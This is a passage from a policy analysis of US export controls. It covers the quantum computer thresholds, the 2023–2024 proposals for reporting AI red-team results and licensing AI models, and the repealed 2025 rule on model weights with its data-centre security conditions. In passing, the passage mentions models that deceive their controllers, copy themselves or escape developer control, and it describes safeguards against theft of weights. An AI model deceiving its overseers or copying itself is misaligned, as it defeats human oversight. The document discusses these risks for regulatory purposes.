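A controlled quantum computer needs an export licence for every destination, including the closest US allies, whereas a polygraph needs one only for destinations marked with an X in the Country Chart. BIS presumes it will approve quantum computer exports to Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of allied countries, and presumes it will deny exports to groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia. For other countries, such as Brazil, officials decide case by case, considering whether the export would strengthen the military of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilise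 the region.

The exception that matters most for allies is License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). It lets companies ship an item without applying for a licence if the destination country's government has adopted equivalent controls on that item. BIS lists the eligible countries for each item on its website. *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* (Smith, 2024) reports that they included Australia, France, Italy and the United Kingdom in September 2024. The Colorado company could therefore sell its machine to a British university without a licence, as long as the United Kingdom was on the list for 4A906. The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the US thresholds, because their companies then get easier access to American equipment.

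The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this approach because the relevant multilateral regime had not adopted the controls. The regimes decide unanimously, and the main one for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. A smaller group of countries could act without Russia's agreement. BIS still cited the duty in section 1758 to seek agreement in the regime.

### Foreign researchers and investors

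The rule also had to deal with quantum technology inside US laboratories. A French engineer at a US company can work with it without a licence. Under the normal rules on deemed exports, the company would have had to apply for a licence for each engineer from China or Russia. BIS concluded that this would be "devastating to the continued progress of future developments in the quantum field". Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees from US universities, and companies everywhere are competing for the same people.

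BIS therefore issued a general licence, which lets companies and universities share controlled quantum technology with these researchers, including new employees, without applying for individual licences. It does not cover anyone on the Entity List or certain other restricted-party lists. The employer must send BIS an annual report with much the same information as a deemed-export application, and must tell BIS within 30 days if one of these employees leaves. BIS can still require a licence for a particular researcher if it is concerned about that person's access.

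The arrangement may be temporary. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told AIP, a US physics organisation, that BIS was keeping the status quo while it gathered information. He expected it to consider a change after about a year. BIS had asked companies how many of their staff would need licences without the exemption, and whether they would move research elsewhere.

Listing a technology also affects who can invest in it. The CFIUS law counts items that BIS controls for regional stability as "critical technologies", and regional stability is one of the reasons BIS gave for controlling quantum computers. A foreign fund that wants a stake in the Colorado company may have to notify CFIUS before it invests, even if it does not plan to export a machine. This requirement could matter more than the export licence to a start-up that depends on foreign money.

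### What the quantum rule does not require

BIS wrote the thresholds to measure technical progress. They don't require anyone to test how a particular machine could be misused. Before selling its machine, the Colorado company doesn't have to try to break weakened encryption with it or assess who might use it to do so. The company also doesn't have to block dangerous programs or check who runs them.

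The rule doesn't require anyone to monitor the machine after delivery. BIS can attach conditions to an individual licence, but a sale under the IEC exception involves no licence. The British university would still have to follow US rules if it resold the machine to somebody in China, but neither the university nor the manufacturer would have to report how researchers used it. The annual reports on foreign staff cover access to technology inside an organisation.

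Entry 4A906 does not mention customers who rent time on a quantum computer over the internet. BIS later wrote a rule on remote access to computing power, but it concerns advanced AI chips and related items, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

These omissions are easier to defend for a quantum computer than for an AI model. A machine with few or unreliable qubits cannot complete a long code-breaking calculation, however skilled or malicious its owner is, so its technical specifications limit the harm it can do. It is also large and needs expert maintenance, which makes it much harder to copy or smuggle than a file of model weights. BIS later applied a technical threshold to AI models too, in entry 4E091, which it removed in November 2026.

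### Clear thresholds that may soon be out of date

The best argument for the quantum thresholds is that companies can apply them without much help. A manufacturer already counts its machine's qubits and measures the error rates because customers want to know them, so its export staff can classify the machine from two numbers and a short list of definitions. Two companies with identical machines should reach the same classification. Other governments can adopt the same numbers, which would be harder if the rule depended on officials' judgement of how dangerous a machine was.

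BIS estimated that the entire rule, including the parts on chips and 3D printing, would lead to 800 additional submissions. At the 29.6 minutes that BIS allows for a licence application, that is about 395 hours of form-filling across all companies. The full burden is probably larger, since this estimate leaves out the time needed to classify products, train staff and wait for a decision.

The error rate is also less certain than the table suggests. BIS defines it as an average but does not specify how or when a company should measure it. A 150-qubit machine might have an error rate of 11 in 10,000 in March and 9 in 10,000 in April, after engineers recalibrate it, and the same hardware would then have crossed the control threshold. A manufacturer could also limit a machine to 99 qubits to stay in a band where controls apply only at lower error rates, although its customers would get a less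 capable product.

A larger problem is that fixed thresholds do not keep up with research. BIS expected a "near-term generation" of machines to reach them. As more laboratories build such machines, the rule will apply to increasingly ordinary equipment unless BIS raises the limits. The limits could also become too generous if researchers find a way to break encryption with fewer qubits or higher error rates. A machine that needs no licence today could then become dangerous without any change to its hardware. The rule sets no date for reviewing the thresholds.

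In the meantime, some of the burden falls on researchers. BIS chose its threshold for cooling systems because the least powerful systems tend to be used for basic research and the most powerful for developing larger quantum computers, but it admitted that the distinction is "not clear-cut". A physics group that needs a powerful refrigerator for an experiment unrelated to quantum computing may therefore face the same rules as a quantum computer manufacturer. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, asked its staff to share information about the new controls with colleagues who might be affected.

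The exemption for foreign researchers removes what could have been the greatest burden, but it depends on a general licence that BIS can withdraw. This makes it harder for a company to plan a long project around an engineer from China.

### No sign of new thresholds in 2025 or 2026

The thresholds appear to have stayed the same since 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) corrected errors in the rule that December, and a June 2026 online copy of the entry, Base's *ECCN 4A906*, still lists a first threshold of 34 qubits and an error rate of 1 in 10,000. No later amendment to the quantum entries has been found.

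Other parts of US quantum policy changed more. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed two executive orders. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders* (2026), the first calls for a large quantum computer at a Department of Energy site and an updated national quantum strategy within 180 days, or by 19 December. It also directs agencies to work with allies to keep sensitive quantum technology from adversaries, and asks Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to assess how advances in commercial quantum computing affect national security. That assessment could give BIS a reason to revise its thresholds.

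The second order requires the government's most important systems to switch, by the end of 2031, to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If this succeeds, an adversary with a powerful quantum computer will be less of a threat to those systems, though it might still be able to decrypt messages it intercepted earlier.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced letters of intent to take stakes in nine US quantum companies, worth roughly $2 billion in total, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Two Executive Orders On Quantum Computing* (2026). If the deals go ahead, Commerce will decide on these companies' export licences and also gain financially when they sell more machines.

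## Plans of 2023 and 2024 to require red teaming of AI models

While BIS was preparing its thresholds for quantum computers, people in and around the US government were planning AI rules based on test results as well as technical measurements. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led BIS to propose that developers report their red-team results. In February 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy, gave the State Department a plan that would eventually create a licensing agency. Members of Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024 and the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act that December. Of these plans, only the executive order took effect, and it is no longer in force.

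| Plan | Who would decide | Legal basis | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | BIS | Defense Production Act | None |
| Gladstone plan | An interagency task force, later a licensing agency | Executive action, later a new statute | Yes, through licences |
| ENFORCE Act | Commerce, after consulting State, Defense and Energy on the definition | ECRA, with amendments | Yes, where Commerce required a licence |
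| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | A new statute | Yes |

### Reports to BIS every quarter

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating cyberattacks, or by deceiving the people meant to control them. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

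It is hard to know before training whether a model will fit this description, so BIS based the reporting requirement on the amount of computation. Its proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, would have required developers to notify BIS of any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). Owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second would also have had to report them. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about twelve days, and longer in practice, because clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum during training.

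A developer planning in spring 2025 to start such a run in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because notifications were due four times a year and covered plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The developer would have had 14 days to complete any unfinished answers and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification.

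The questions had to cover the developer's training activities, ownership of the model weights, and protection of the weights and the training process against intruders. They also had to cover red teaming. BIS wanted to know whether tests had shown that a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. The developer would also have described what it had done to improve the results.

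However, the proposal did not require developers to run any of these tests. A company that did little red teaming would have had little to report, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not have ordered it to test more or to delay a release. The BIS announcement called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposal contained no such standards.

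BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that also underlies CFIUS, instead of ECRA. Export controls would not have suited the purpose well, because a company that trains and tests a model within the United States has not necessarily exported anything. The Defense Production Act lets the President demand reports and inspect records to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and secure. BIS also argued that the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models.

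This reasoning is convincing for a model that a missile manufacturer might buy, but less so for one that mostly helps students with essays. BIS could reply that an adversary might misuse the essay-writing model, and that defence companies would then have to build countermeasures. Even so, the provision BIS cited is about gathering information, so it would have been a weak basis for ordering a developer to change or withhold a model. The Act also required BIS to keep the answers confidential unless the President decided that secrecy harmed national defence, so the public would probably not have learned how the models performed.

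The reporting burden looked modest. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies, all large technology firms, exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company if 15 had to report.

BIS had already required developers to provide some of this information in a January 2024 survey. A year later President Trump revoked several of Biden's directives, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) notes. Executive Order 14110 was one of them. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

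### Gladstone's task force and licensing agency

The State Department commissioned Gladstone's plan in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and other organisations. A notice on the first page states that the views are the authors' own, not the State Department's.

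The plan was meant to reduce the risks that people would use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers would lose control of it. It called for the executive branch to introduce interim safeguards within one to three years, on the expectation that ordinary policymaking would be too slow. An AI Observatory would keep the government informed about the technology. Developers of advanced systems would have to follow "responsible AI development and adoption" safeguards, and an interagency AI Safety Task Force would coordinate and oversee them. Export controls and other restrictions on the AI supply chain would give the government time to prepare a permanent system.

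Like the export licensing committees, the task force brought several agencies together. The executive summary, however, did not name the members, set a voting procedure or identify a law that would let the task force compel a developer to comply. It also described the safeguards in general terms, without specifying any tests.

In the longer term, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licences. A company above a certain threshold would need permission to train a model and to release it. Red teaming could inform the release decision, but at the training stage there would be no finished model to test, so officials would have to rely on the company's plans, its security and the amount of computation.

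Congress would also pass laws on civil and criminal liability and on emergency powers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), writes that these powers would range from suspending a single licence to imposing a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the government could not later justify its action.

The authors suggested that regulators set the thresholds using a "breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. Their example aimed for 18 months for a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Mowshowitz, the example placed models in successively stricter tiers starting at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and banned the development of models in the top tier. GPT-4 itself, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, belonged in that tier, although OpenAI had released it almost a year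 earlier.

Harris, the lead author, replied that the numbers were only examples of how to calculate consistent limits, not recommendations. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat them as a proposal anyway. He thought the lowest realistic limit for a ban was 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the limit in the example.

Gladstone AI made its case to Congress in a policy guide in June 2024, but the government created neither the licensing agency nor a task force that could enforce the safeguards. The nearest equivalent was TRAINS, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes as a group of agencies that work together on testing AI for national security risks.

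### The ENFORCE Act and exports of AI systems

The sponsors of the ENFORCE Act wanted to use the existing export control system instead of creating a new agency. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill with three colleagues from both parties. He argued that BIS could stop shipments of advanced chips to China but lacked clear legal authority over exports of AI systems, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*.

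The bill, whose full title is the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), would have amended ECRA to let the President require licences for exporting "covered" AI systems, including their weights, and for many other activities by US persons that supported such systems.

The interim definition of a covered system depended on what the system could do, with no threshold for size or computation. It listed much the same dangers as Executive Order 14110. It also included systems that could reasonably be expected to develop dangerous abilities because they resembled models in which such abilities had appeared unexpectedly. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition in consultation with State, Defense and Energy. All four departments vote on disputed export licences, but the other three would have had no vote on the definition,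 so Commerce could have adopted one that they all opposed.

The bill did not require developers to test for these abilities. A company that did thorough red teaming might have discovered that it needed a licence, while a less careful competitor exported a similar model without one. The part of the definition about expected abilities would have reduced the competitor's advantage but not removed it.

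The bill's potential effect on work inside the United States is also unclear. The licensing power covered activities that "may support" the development or use of a covered system, and it applied to US persons "wherever located". Read literally, this could have included an engineer in Seattle training a model for American customers. The sponsors were concerned about exports to adversaries, and BIS might never have used the power at home, but these provisions did not rule it out.

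The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. The American Institute of Physics' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* lists no later action, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress in January 2025. That same month, BIS put controls on model weights under the existing ECRA, so it evidently thought it already had enough authority.

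### A review office with the power to stop a release

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act came closest to combining red teaming with the power to withhold a model. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024. They compared its evaluations to CFIUS reviews in an announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan.

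Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Commerce would have set up an AI Safety Review Office, headed by an Under Secretary whom the Senate had to confirm. The office would have worked with eight agencies:

- the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services
- BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both part of Commerce
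- the National Nuclear Security Administration
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Security Agency.

Each agency would have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The State Department was not on the list, although the President could have added it.

The bill applied to models that were accessible to users in the United States, were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations. It could therefore have required a review of a Chinese chatbot available in Texas, but not of an American model available only to foreign users, whose access export controls are meant to restrict.

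The bill would have required developers to follow standards for red teaming during development and training, and separate cybersecurity standards for protecting the weights. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The evaluation would have measured how much the model increased a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The bill did not require developers to monitor how customers used a model after its release.

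The office could then have started a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce these risks. It would have had to give the developer an explanation and could have given technical feedback. The developer could have asked for a second review and appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with up to 90 days for each. If the developer did one after the other, and the office took the five days allowed to report the result of each review, the process could have lasted 280 days. By comparison, an export licence dispute can reach the President in 90 days.

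The bill prohibited the release of a model after the office had banned it, but did not explicitly make a developer wait for the review to finish. The Secretary could have required this wait through regulations on timing. Without such regulations, a developer could have published a model's weights the day after submitting its results, and a later ban would not have removed copies that others had already downloaded.

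Unlike CFIUS, the office would also not have needed a consensus. The Under Secretary would have decided alone, consulting the other agencies as "appropriate", and they would have had no right to appeal. But unlike ECRA, the bill did not exempt decisions from ordinary court review, so a developer could probably have challenged a ban in court.

Developers who broke the bill's rules would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the bill the first federal legislation to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. The senators introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

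### Cost, evidence and open models

Critics of AI regulation often warned that it would slow American companies down and help China. According to Mowshowitz, Harris and colleagues replied that their rules would affect only a few developers and that some loss of speed was necessary to avoid a catastrophe. They added that better security would make American models harder for foreign rivals to steal. Mowshowitz largely agreed, but he thought that the thresholds in the worked example would badly damage competitiveness and drive development to countries such as the United Kingdom. He expected little harm if the thresholds were higher, and Harris and colleagues had left that choice to a future regulator.

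Other critics thought the dangers were too speculative. Gladstone AI named Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as AI researchers who considered the risk of extinction very low. It answered that other leading researchers disagreed, and that the main AI companies expected human-level AI within five years. Mowshowitz shared the report's conclusions but doubted that it would persuade a sceptic. It quoted three worried insiders from about two hundred conversations, and he wanted to know how many of the others agreed with them. He also argued that if the government waited for conclusive evidence, the evidence might come too late to act on.

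This argument applied less to the Senate bill, because the office could have required tests only for weapons and cyber risks, which testers can measure against a baseline. The office could not have required a test of whether a model would escape its developer's control, which was one of Gladstone's two main concerns.

Mowshowitz thought the authors had neglected a better objection, that governments regulate badly. Interest groups change a rule before it takes effect, and large companies later learn to use it to their advantage. He still thought imperfect regulation was better than none, given the stakes.

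Readers of his article pointed out that a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models, because developers can get the same abilities with less computation as training methods improve. The threshold also gives developers a reason to look for more efficient training methods. BIS planned to update its reporting threshold by regulation. Under the Senate bill, Commerce could only have recommended changes to Congress, which would have had to pass another law.

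Developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, had the most to lose. Executive Order 14110 only required them to report, but according to TIME, the Gladstone report said the government should "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

The ENFORCE Act could have removed a legal defence for developers who claimed that published weights were information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law on economic emergency powers, bars the President from using those powers to restrict the flow of information across borders, except for items under certain export controls. The ENFORCE Act would have updated this exception to include controls under ECRA.

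The Senate bill treated publishing weights as a release and defined developers to include anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose. A university group that adapted a published model might have had to meet cybersecurity standards for protecting its weights, even though anyone could already download them.

Supporters of restrictions could reply that publishing a model cannot be undone. Mowshowitz added that if dangerous open models spread, the government might later try to control every computer that could run them, which would be far more intrusive than licensing a few developers. These are good reasons to review the most capable open models before publication, but not to impose the same duties on everyone who later adapts them.

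### What replaced the plans

The Trump administration did not take up any of the four plans in 2025. Its AI Action Plan that July contained more than 100 policy directives intended to secure American leadership in AI. The government continued to red-team models by agreement with developers. In June 2026, BIS used its existing authority under section 1758 of ECRA to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

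By August 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier AI safety, and Congress was considering new bills. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim is broad. If it is accurate, the administration was stopping releases much as Romney's office could have done, but without having to explain its decisions or make them within 90 days.

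## The January 2025 rule on AI model weights and its security conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first US export control on AI models themselves in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the weights of the most advanced models. It also required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign country. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the strictest security conditions.

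BIS combined controls on model weights and advanced chips because a hostile government can get an advanced model either by obtaining the weights or by training its own, which takes thousands of these chips. BIS had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but Chinese companies had reportedly bought the chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

### What it takes to reach 10²⁶ operations

Entry 4E091 covered a model's weights if its developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same number BIS had proposed for its reporting requirement. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would have crossed the threshold.

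By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, after about 17 trillion tokens.

The number of chips this requires follows from total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip performance, which multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. At 16 bits, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of this speed in practice, reaching the threshold takes about 96 days with 30,000 chips and more than ten years with 750.

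BIS called computation a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that models with the same design generally improve with more computation, and noted that developers decide how much to use before training. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored models below that threshold around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

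The threshold could also rise, because BIS saw no reason to control a model's weights when anyone could download a better model. A second note to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and the Department of Energy would decide which published model was the most capable. If matching it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a private model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence.

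### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied worldwide, but a new licence exception removed it for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, as long as they stored the weights securely. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list included ten of the 27 members of the European Union but excluded Poland, a NATO ally.

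Headquarters mattered more than location. These examples concern a model above the threshold with unpublished weights:

| Recipient | Where it would store the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US company | Brazil | No licence if the site meets the security conditions |
| German company | Germany | No licence if the site meets the security conditions |
| Brazilian company | Germany | Presumption of denial |
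| Polish company | Poland | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company | Anywhere | Presumption of denial |

The regulation presumed denial only for recipients with headquarters outside the United States and the partner countries, although one passage of BIS's explanation said the presumption would apply to every application. BIS justified the strict policy by the harm a single failure could do. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might have the model's full abilities permanently, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

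The rule placed no new restrictions on chatbots or application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. A Brazilian company could still use the model over the internet. The rule also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from the deemed-export requirement. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without applying for a licence.

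### Models trained abroad on US chips

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies produced in their own countries, if the model was trained on controlled chips or servers that were subject to US rules. BIS had found that many foreign developers used such equipment. A French company that trained a large model in France on Nvidia chips could have stored the weights at its own secure sites in Japan, but it would have needed a US licence to send them to a bank in India, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Later fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips would not have exempted the model from the rule.

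Foreign companies that trained models inside the United States exported nothing until they took the weights home, so BIS told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if such a customer had its headquarters outside the United States and the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed to apply for one.

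### Guards, background checks and a limit on data rates

BIS put the security conditions in a 19-paragraph supplement on data centres. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the supplement. Three of its paragraphs applied to any site that stored controlled weights under the licence exception. They were the most detailed cybersecurity requirements for AI in US export controls up to that point.

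The first of the three required the site to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level for cloud services that handle unclassified government data, plus nine further controls from the federal catalogue that FedRAMP draws on. One of the nine is facility penetration testing, in which testers try to get past a building's physical barriers. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year, and the results had to be available to BIS.

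Under the rule's physical security conditions, server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to detect tampering, plan for attempts to seize the chips, and analyse who might attack the site, where it was vulnerable, how likely an attack was and what damage would follow. This risk assessment covered the building and its systems but not what the model could do for a user.

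The cybersecurity paragraph dealt with theft of the weights. Operators had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used. They also had to work out the outgoing data rate each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose, monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

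A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Someone could copy it in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, roughly the rate at which 300 fast chat sessions together produce text. Any busy commercial service would send out data faster than that, so it would need the narrow API. An attacker could extract the file through such an API only by finding a flaw in it, and a cap on the data rate would give staff time to notice.

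The personnel paragraph required operators to vet everyone with access to the site or its systems. Operators could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo, or for a company on the Entity List. Former employees of other companies from those countries needed additional checks. Each operator also had to have a programme to detect insider threats that followed federal guidance.

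These conditions applied to weights that left the United States. A developer that kept its weights on its own servers in Texas, and sought no special status for data centres abroad, did not have to meet them. A spy could still steal the weights from those servers, but export controls gave BIS no general power to regulate the security of weights kept in the United States.

### Approved data centres

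The rest of the supplement set terms for data centre operators that wanted to become validated end-users, which could receive many advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply once to cover data centres in most of the world. Other companies needed separate approval for each country, and their government first had to reach an arrangement with the United States.

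An approved operator had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and admit BIS inspectors. Operators approved for a single country also had to list their customers. Operators had to report chips stolen in transit within 30 days, but the supplement set no such deadline for stolen weights.

Operators approved for a single country could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100 chips there in early 2025 and about 316,000 in 2027. BIS wanted these clusters to stay about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. But by the estimate above, 40,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 75 days. BIS therefore also required approved operators to get permission before training a controlled model outside the United States and the partner countries.

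### Anyone could publish a model

A developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights. Entry 4E091 excluded published models, in line with BIS's general practice, and the security supplement stated that nothing in it prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could also train a published model further and keep the new version private without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

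The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for not controlling published model weights. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its experts judged that the best private models were more capable than the published ones. Published weights also let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build some of the leading translation tools. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and said the government would continue to watch for new risks.

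This was a reasonable judgement about the models of January 2025, but it left a large gap for later ones. If BIS had refused to let a developer send its weights to one Polish company, the developer could still legally have posted them online for everyone, including the Chinese military. The main obstacle was commercial self-interest, since a company that gives its weights away loses much of what it could charge for. Developers whose business depends on wide adoption have less reason to withhold their weights.

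Publishing a model would also have weakened the control on other models. The second note compared private models with the best published one anywhere, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the threshold for American companies by publishing a strong model. BIS accepted this because it expected capable models to keep appearing abroad and thought controls on anything behind the frontier would be ineffective.

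### Counting computation instead of testing models

The rule did not require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The benchmarks in the second note measured general ability and were used only to identify models that needed no licence. When BIS reviewed an application, it would consider whether the recipient might divert the weights and how well the recipient would protect them.

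Suppose one developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model mainly on computer code, and the model becomes extremely good at finding flaws in software. Another uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general model that is worse at this. Only the second developer needs a licence. Red teaming would reveal this difference in ability, but even if the first developer did it voluntarily, the results would not bring its model under 4E091.

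As with the earlier reporting proposal, a company could determine before training whether the control would apply by counting operations. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and said it would consider them. It also argued that slower diffusion would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. This depended on someone testing the models, which the US government did only by agreement with developers.

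### Opposition from chipmakers and partners

Much of the public opposition concerned chips. Nvidia opposed the rule when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported Nvidia and AMD's argument that limits on more than 100 countries could push some of them to buy Chinese technology instead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had made 120 countries doubt whether they could rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected to the "second-tier status" of dozens of countries and said EU members were no security risk.

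The point about trust doesn't depend on the companies' obvious interest in selling more chips. A government planning to run a data centre for ten years has to consider whether Washington will cut its allocation in the third year. BIS had set allocations only up to 2027 and planned to review later ones every year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

The objection is weaker for model weights, because most foreign customers only want to use a model and could still do so through an API without storing it. The industry was also divided. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule. A more selective repeal could have removed the chip limits for friendly countries and kept the security conditions for weights.

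### Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department said the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a replacement that would allow sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

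A press release does not remove a regulation, however, and the security supplement was still in an online copy of the regulations checked in August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring a rule that was legally in effect. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office to determine whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new rules.

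The incomplete repeal also created doubt about whether an older control on chips for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft for review that was expected to replace parts of the January 2025 rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have set conditions for large chip purchases, and buyers making the largest purchases would have had to invest in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

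BIS formally repealed the January 2025 rule in November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the scheduled publication date, when the repeal would take effect. BIS stated in the new rule that it had never enforced the old one, so there is no record of how well the security conditions would have protected model weights. Entry 4E091 had stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but for the two Anthropic models in June 2026, BIS used an is-informed letter instead of enforcing it.

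## Government red teaming by agreement, 2024 to 2026

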